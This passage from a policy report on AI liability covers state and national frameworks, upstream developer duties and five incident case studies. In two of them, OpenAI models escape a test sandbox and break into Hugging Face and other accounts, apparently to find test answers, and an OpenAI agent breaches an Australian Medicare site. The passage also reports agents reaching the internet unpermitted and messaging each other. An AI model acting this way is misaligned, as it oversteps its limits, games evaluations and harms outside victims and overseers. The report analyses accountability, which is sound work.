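Colorado's law is the most likely to correct the mistake, because a reviewer who opens the current policy will see that the exclusion is gone. But the customer has to ask for the review, and the insurer only has to provide it if doing so is commercially reasonable, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. None of these laws specifically requires the insurer to delete the old document or look for other customers it has wrongly refused.

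The AI company's position in Colorado is uncertain. According to an analysis on Mondaq, liability depends on the intended use. A company that sells a general language model could therefore argue that it never intended the model to decide insurance claims. That argument would be much weaker if its sales staff had demonstrated the model to insurers.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI was the first government framework aimed specifically at AI agents, according to Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website. The voluntary framework asks organisations to limit what an agent can do before they use it, keep named people meaningfully accountable, build technical controls, and help users take responsibility. Laws elsewhere mostly give users rights, but this framework also gives them some responsibility for safety.

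*AI Governance Roundtable #1*, by Norhashim, describes a meeting where officials, companies and academics compared an AI developer to a supplier of raw materials and to a maker of components. A steel mill is responsible for the quality of its steel but not for every bridge built with it. A brake manufacturer makes design choices that affect how the car behaves, and may be the only company that knows about a flaw, so it should bear more of the liability. The comparison with brakes is more convincing for a rented language model because, although the model has many uses, like steel, its developer knows much more about its flaws than the customer does.

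AI developers have also been compared to universities, which are not responsible for what their graduates do. The comparison works better for models that anyone can download than for rented ones, which the developer can still monitor and switch off.

The participants also said banks had begun to negotiate special contract terms with developers, because regulators hold banks directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems. But if the law is unclear about who must do what, deployers may demand more information than they need, which takes up developers' time and may expose trade secrets.

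### The case for duties upstream

A financial regulator usually supervises the bank or insurer, not the company that trained its AI model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach will often fail. Such rules assume that the regulated firm can foresee and control the risks of its work, but developers and integrators may have built the risks into an AI agent before the firm used it.

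They give three reasons why the firm may not know about such a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not have noticed it, or it may arise only when several companies' technologies work together. The firm could in theory demand the missing information in its contract, but suppliers resist, and the firm may not know what to ask for.

Placing all the duties on the firm can also discourage it from looking for problems. If a bank's monitoring finds bias in its lending software, the results may be evidence that it has broken financial, data protection and AI rules at once. A bank that monitored less could claim it did not know about the bias. Reed and colleagues think firms will prefer not to know when information arrives too late to prevent harm but early enough to make them liable.

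One proposal would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible and add duties for its suppliers. Regulators can impose these duties indirectly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to obtain certain promises from the companies that run their IT, including access for auditors and notice of important problems, and IT suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers. Regulators can also oversee suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the supplier must then assess itself every year and rehearse for incidents.

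Microsoft funded the research. The company sells AI services to regulated firms, so it would probably face more duties under these proposals. That makes the conclusion harder to dismiss as serving the sponsor's interests.

The main objection is that developers cannot foresee how customers will use a general model. Reed and colleagues accept much of this. A developer can document bias in its training data, but it probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. If every country's financial, media and data regulators extended their rules to the same developer, some of the rules would conflict. A large AI company could hire lawyers to handle the conflicts, while a small one might stop selling to regulated firms.

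The objection is strong against requiring a developer to prevent every harm that follows from its model, but much weaker against requiring it to test for general faults and disclose what it finds. The developer can discover how its model handles conflicting documents without knowing about kitchen floors, and the insurer, once warned, can work out what this means for its policies. Regulating only the deployer also has a possible drawback, because in Laufer and colleagues' model a weak rule of that kind can lead the developer to invest less in safety.

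Disclosure also has limits. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for detailed procedures that companies can treat as boxes to tick. A developer could send an insurer 200 pages on a model's limitations and not mention the conflicting documents until page 140.

### Agents from several companies

Both upstream and downstream duties are harder to apply when AI agents delegate work to other agents. Suppose the insurer's claims agent gets a repair estimate from another company's agent, which gets its prices from a third agent. The customer is underpaid, although each agent's work looks reasonable by itself.

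Anita Srinivasan identifies problems with three legal doctrines that might apply. American product liability law has rules for manufacturers who assemble parts, but those rules assume someone chose the parts in advance, and here an agent chose them during the task. An employer-style rule makes a company liable for agents acting on its authority, but the insurer may not have known the third agent existed. A court could hold several companies liable together, but to decide how much each contributed, it would need records of what passed between the agents, and many systems do not keep these records.

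She proposes that regulators require a log of every handover between agents and a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer. She also wants explicit rules for dividing liability. These might start by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, while letting that developer try to prove otherwise.

The gap is probably narrower for the customer than for the companies. The insurer still owes the full payment under the policy, whichever agent made the mistake. It also let its agent choose partners freely, when it could have restricted the agent to an approved list. The missing records matter most when the insurer tries to recover money from the other companies, or when a victim has no contract with any of them.

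### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had more practice with older laws, and have used data protection law against both an organisation that used an automated system and a developer that offered one to the public. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this and held the authority responsible for using the system. In 2023, Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT because it included personal data in its answers without a legal basis.

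An investigation by the regulator Ofcom into illegal AI-generated images on the platform X showed a gap in British online safety law. Ofcom could examine how X protected its users from seeing the images, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them. The new EU ban covers the creation of some such images, but it has been in effect for only a few days.

The AI laws provide little evidence yet because many of the duties in the EU, Colorado and New York have not begun. Pending lawsuits may settle some questions of liability before regulators do. Penalties also vary. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

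The EU has also divided enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other deployers. If the insurer's assistant fails because of both the model and an old document, an Irish regulator may have to ask the AI Office about the model while it investigates the document itself.

In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. An insurer that failed to explain its refusals could send the explanations late and pay no penalty. If the state brings few cases in the first years, it could mean that companies are obeying the law, that they are correcting violations after a warning, or that nobody is checking.

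## AI incidents and who answered for them

The new AI laws have produced little evidence so far about who answers for AI harm, so the best guide is what happened after particular incidents. Five incidents have enough public documentation to examine who could have prevented the harm, who knew of the danger, whom they told and when, and who had to answer for it.

These five incidents are a biased sample, because the public usually hears of an incident when somebody died, sued or admitted fault, and seldom hears of a danger that an employee removed in time.

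### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

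The NTSB also found causes in how Uber designed its software and ran its tests. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one. Managers rarely checked the footage Uber recorded of its drivers, and the test programme had no operational safety manager.

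The Information, a technology news site, reported that Uber manager Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that the cars were often in accidents and that some drivers seemed poorly trained. He wanted a second person back in each car.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A county attorney had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death and lost its permission to test in Arizona.

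Porter and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term, and in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she argued that an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her main cases were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. She thought public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and neglected the design of the systems they were trying to control.

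Vasquez only partly fits the description. Unlike the claims handler with sixty files, she could have done what the job required when it mattered. But people are predictably bad at watching a car drive itself for hours, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. So she may deserve some blame and still have taken too much of it.

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) mentions the Uber case and recommends that every AI system have one documented human owner, "not a committee". It also cites evidence that people over-rely on automated advice less when they are accountable for their performance or accuracy, which is a reason to hold operators responsible for something. At Uber, though, a useful owner would have needed the power to put a second person back in the car. If a company names an owner who lacks the power to make such changes, it may only be choosing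 who will take the blame for the next failure.

### Images made with Grok

One company, xAI, filled nearly every role in the Grok incident. It developed the chatbot, ran the service and owned X, the social network where many people used it. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to make them look undressed or nearly undressed.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check whether the adults had consented or what the original pictures looked like, so the number of victims is uncertain.

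Elon Musk, who ran xAI, held users responsible, writing on 3 January 2026 that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The users deserved blame, since Grok was mostly doing what they asked. But punishing them one at a time is slow, and xAI could reduce the harm from all of them at once. It limited image-making on X to paying customers on 9 January, and five days later announced that it had blocked such edits of real people for everyone. Reuters journalists still obtained sexualised images in tests published in February.

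Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing is a weak defence of xAI here. Unlike a request for a phishing email, a request to undress the person in a photograph can usually be recognised as harmful when it is made, and honest users lose very little if it is refused.

xAI also had warning. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had made topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift for a reporter who had not asked for nudity, and consumer groups called for an investigation. CNN reported in January, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. Three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before.

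By the end of January, regulators in Britain, the EU and California had opened investigations. One woman sued xAI over images of herself, including one that she said Grok had made from a photograph of her at 14. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas, even though her complaint was about what other users had done to her.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

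In most of the lawsuits over chatbots, the injured person was the user. The claims below are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google, which she alleged had helped build the underlying technology. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. A trial would have tested how far responsibility extends up the supply chain. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several like it, so no jury will decide how much responsibility each company bore for the harm.

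The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nothing ended the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, into a week. Safety staff had made the same complaint to The Washington Post.

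OpenAI argued in its November 2025 reply that any harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk before he began using it.

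Many American courts still hold manufacturers liable for misuse they could have foreseen, so misuse is a stronger defence when it was unforeseeable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, so the company knew that people in crisis were using its product. OpenAI can also use the figure to dispute causation, because in a group that large some people would have died whatever the chatbot wrote.

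The defence also leaves prevention to the party least able to do it. In the three-party economic model, that arrangement achieved almost nothing. A distressed teenager is probably an extreme example of such a party.

A misuse defence is even harder to make when the victim never used the product. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her.

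Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states' approach avoids part of the misuse defence, because whether a company misled its customers depends more on what it told them than on what one boy typed.

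### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had left off the safeguards it uses for customers so it could measure the models' full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. They also got into accounts at four other services.

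OpenAI had the best chance to prevent this, and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. When related activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. They fixed the immediate faults, and the tests resumed.

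OpenAI also had monitoring software that could have helped, but was not running it on these tests. It later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Some of the agents identified the attack as wrong and refused to take part, but the others carried on.

Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

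Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details about the attack, while OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Five days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short list. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, together with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The delay was partly justified because OpenAI was still examining its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, but for a month outsiders learned more from Hugging Face than from OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack.

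OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and slowed its testing (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence. A small firm with no standing in the AI industry might have received much less attention.

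### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

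| Period in 2026 | Length | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | In OpenAI's records, until a review of past agent activity found it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | With OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | With Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |

The 29 days are a minimum, because OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August and may have found it earlier. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness five days after the email, but the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until the ninth day.

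OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the four weeks of silence to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information early. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not written.

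OpenAI told Hugging Face about its connection to the attack within about a day of discovering it. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. Two cases can't prove that outside pressure made the difference, and the Hugging Face breach was also much more serious. But a company that holds the only evidence of its own mistake has an obvious reason to delay disclosure while it keeps checking the facts.

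The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider importance early on. The government was reviewing its own conduct, so its criticism of itself is more credible than its praise.

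In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach and promised an Australian task force. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the government would pursue criminal charges if it could but had not yet determined who was legally responsible. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that six weeks later, Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

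Computer crime laws often require intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the agent to break in. Officials have suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. A court would then examine the company's precautions, and prosecutors would not need to prove that an employee meant to do wrong.

### Victims outside the supply chain

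In both attacks, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. It trained the models, ran them on its own systems and gave them their tasks. Services Australia and Hugging Face had none of these roles in the tests. They had no contract covering the tests, no warning of them and no way to inspect the models.

Herzberg, a pedestrian, was not a developer, deployer or user, and neither were many of the women in the Grok images. Dividing safety work among those three groups therefore gave these victims no role and no one to complain to.

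Market pressure is also weaker in such cases. Unlike the customers in Tsoy's model, a government agency that has bought nothing cannot reward a safer product or switch to a competitor, so pressure on the developer has to come from something else, such as a fine, a lawsuit or public anger.

Outsiders can do some of the work themselves. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated" and urged Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, because criminals will use similar agents on purpose. PM&C likewise wants agencies to replace old technology and put fewer systems on the internet. But the advice is awkward coming from the company whose agent got in, and it leaves outsiders paying to guard against a risk that someone else created. An outsider also needs a contact at the developer who will answer quickly, and the developer needs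 to know whom to call, because an inbox checked once a day is too slow.

### Where each case went wrong

The five cases involve four kinds of failure, and most involve more than one.

| Failure | Where it happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the task | Uber had no safety manager for its test operations | Appointing one before the cars went on the road |
| Someone saw the problem but lacked authority | Miller could warn Uber's executives but apparently could not ground the cars | Power to suspend testing until executives replied |
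| Someone had the task and the authority but did not act in time | xAI left the image tool open after earlier warnings; OpenAI let flagged conversations continue, if the Raines are right | An outside body that can order a change, or a penalty large enough to matter |
| Information stopped at a boundary | OpenAI waited to tell Services Australia; one of its teams saw signs that the July responders did not understand | A deadline for reporting and a named person to receive the report |

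The Hugging Face case shows that information can fail to reach the right people within one company as easily as between two. The case is also hard to classify, because monitoring may have been missing either because nobody was responsible for extending it to these tests or because somebody was and put it off. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a run, which suggests that people had been unsure of both.

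Vasquez had a task and the power to brake, so she belongs in the third row with xAI. Yet she is the only person in these five cases known to have a criminal conviction. Prosecutors could show what she was doing in the seconds before the crash, but a staffing decision that several managers made months earlier is much harder to prosecute.

Counting the rows would not show which failure is most common, because cases where someone had the power to act and did not use it are more likely to reach the courts and the newspapers. When nobody had the task, there may be no one to sue and no ignored email for a journalist to find.

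Differences in how developers search for and disclose incidents also distort the record. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and has spent over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Anthropic and Meta have also reported similar incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to the country's government systems and found none. A developer that has not searched its records could truthfully report that it knows of no incidents.
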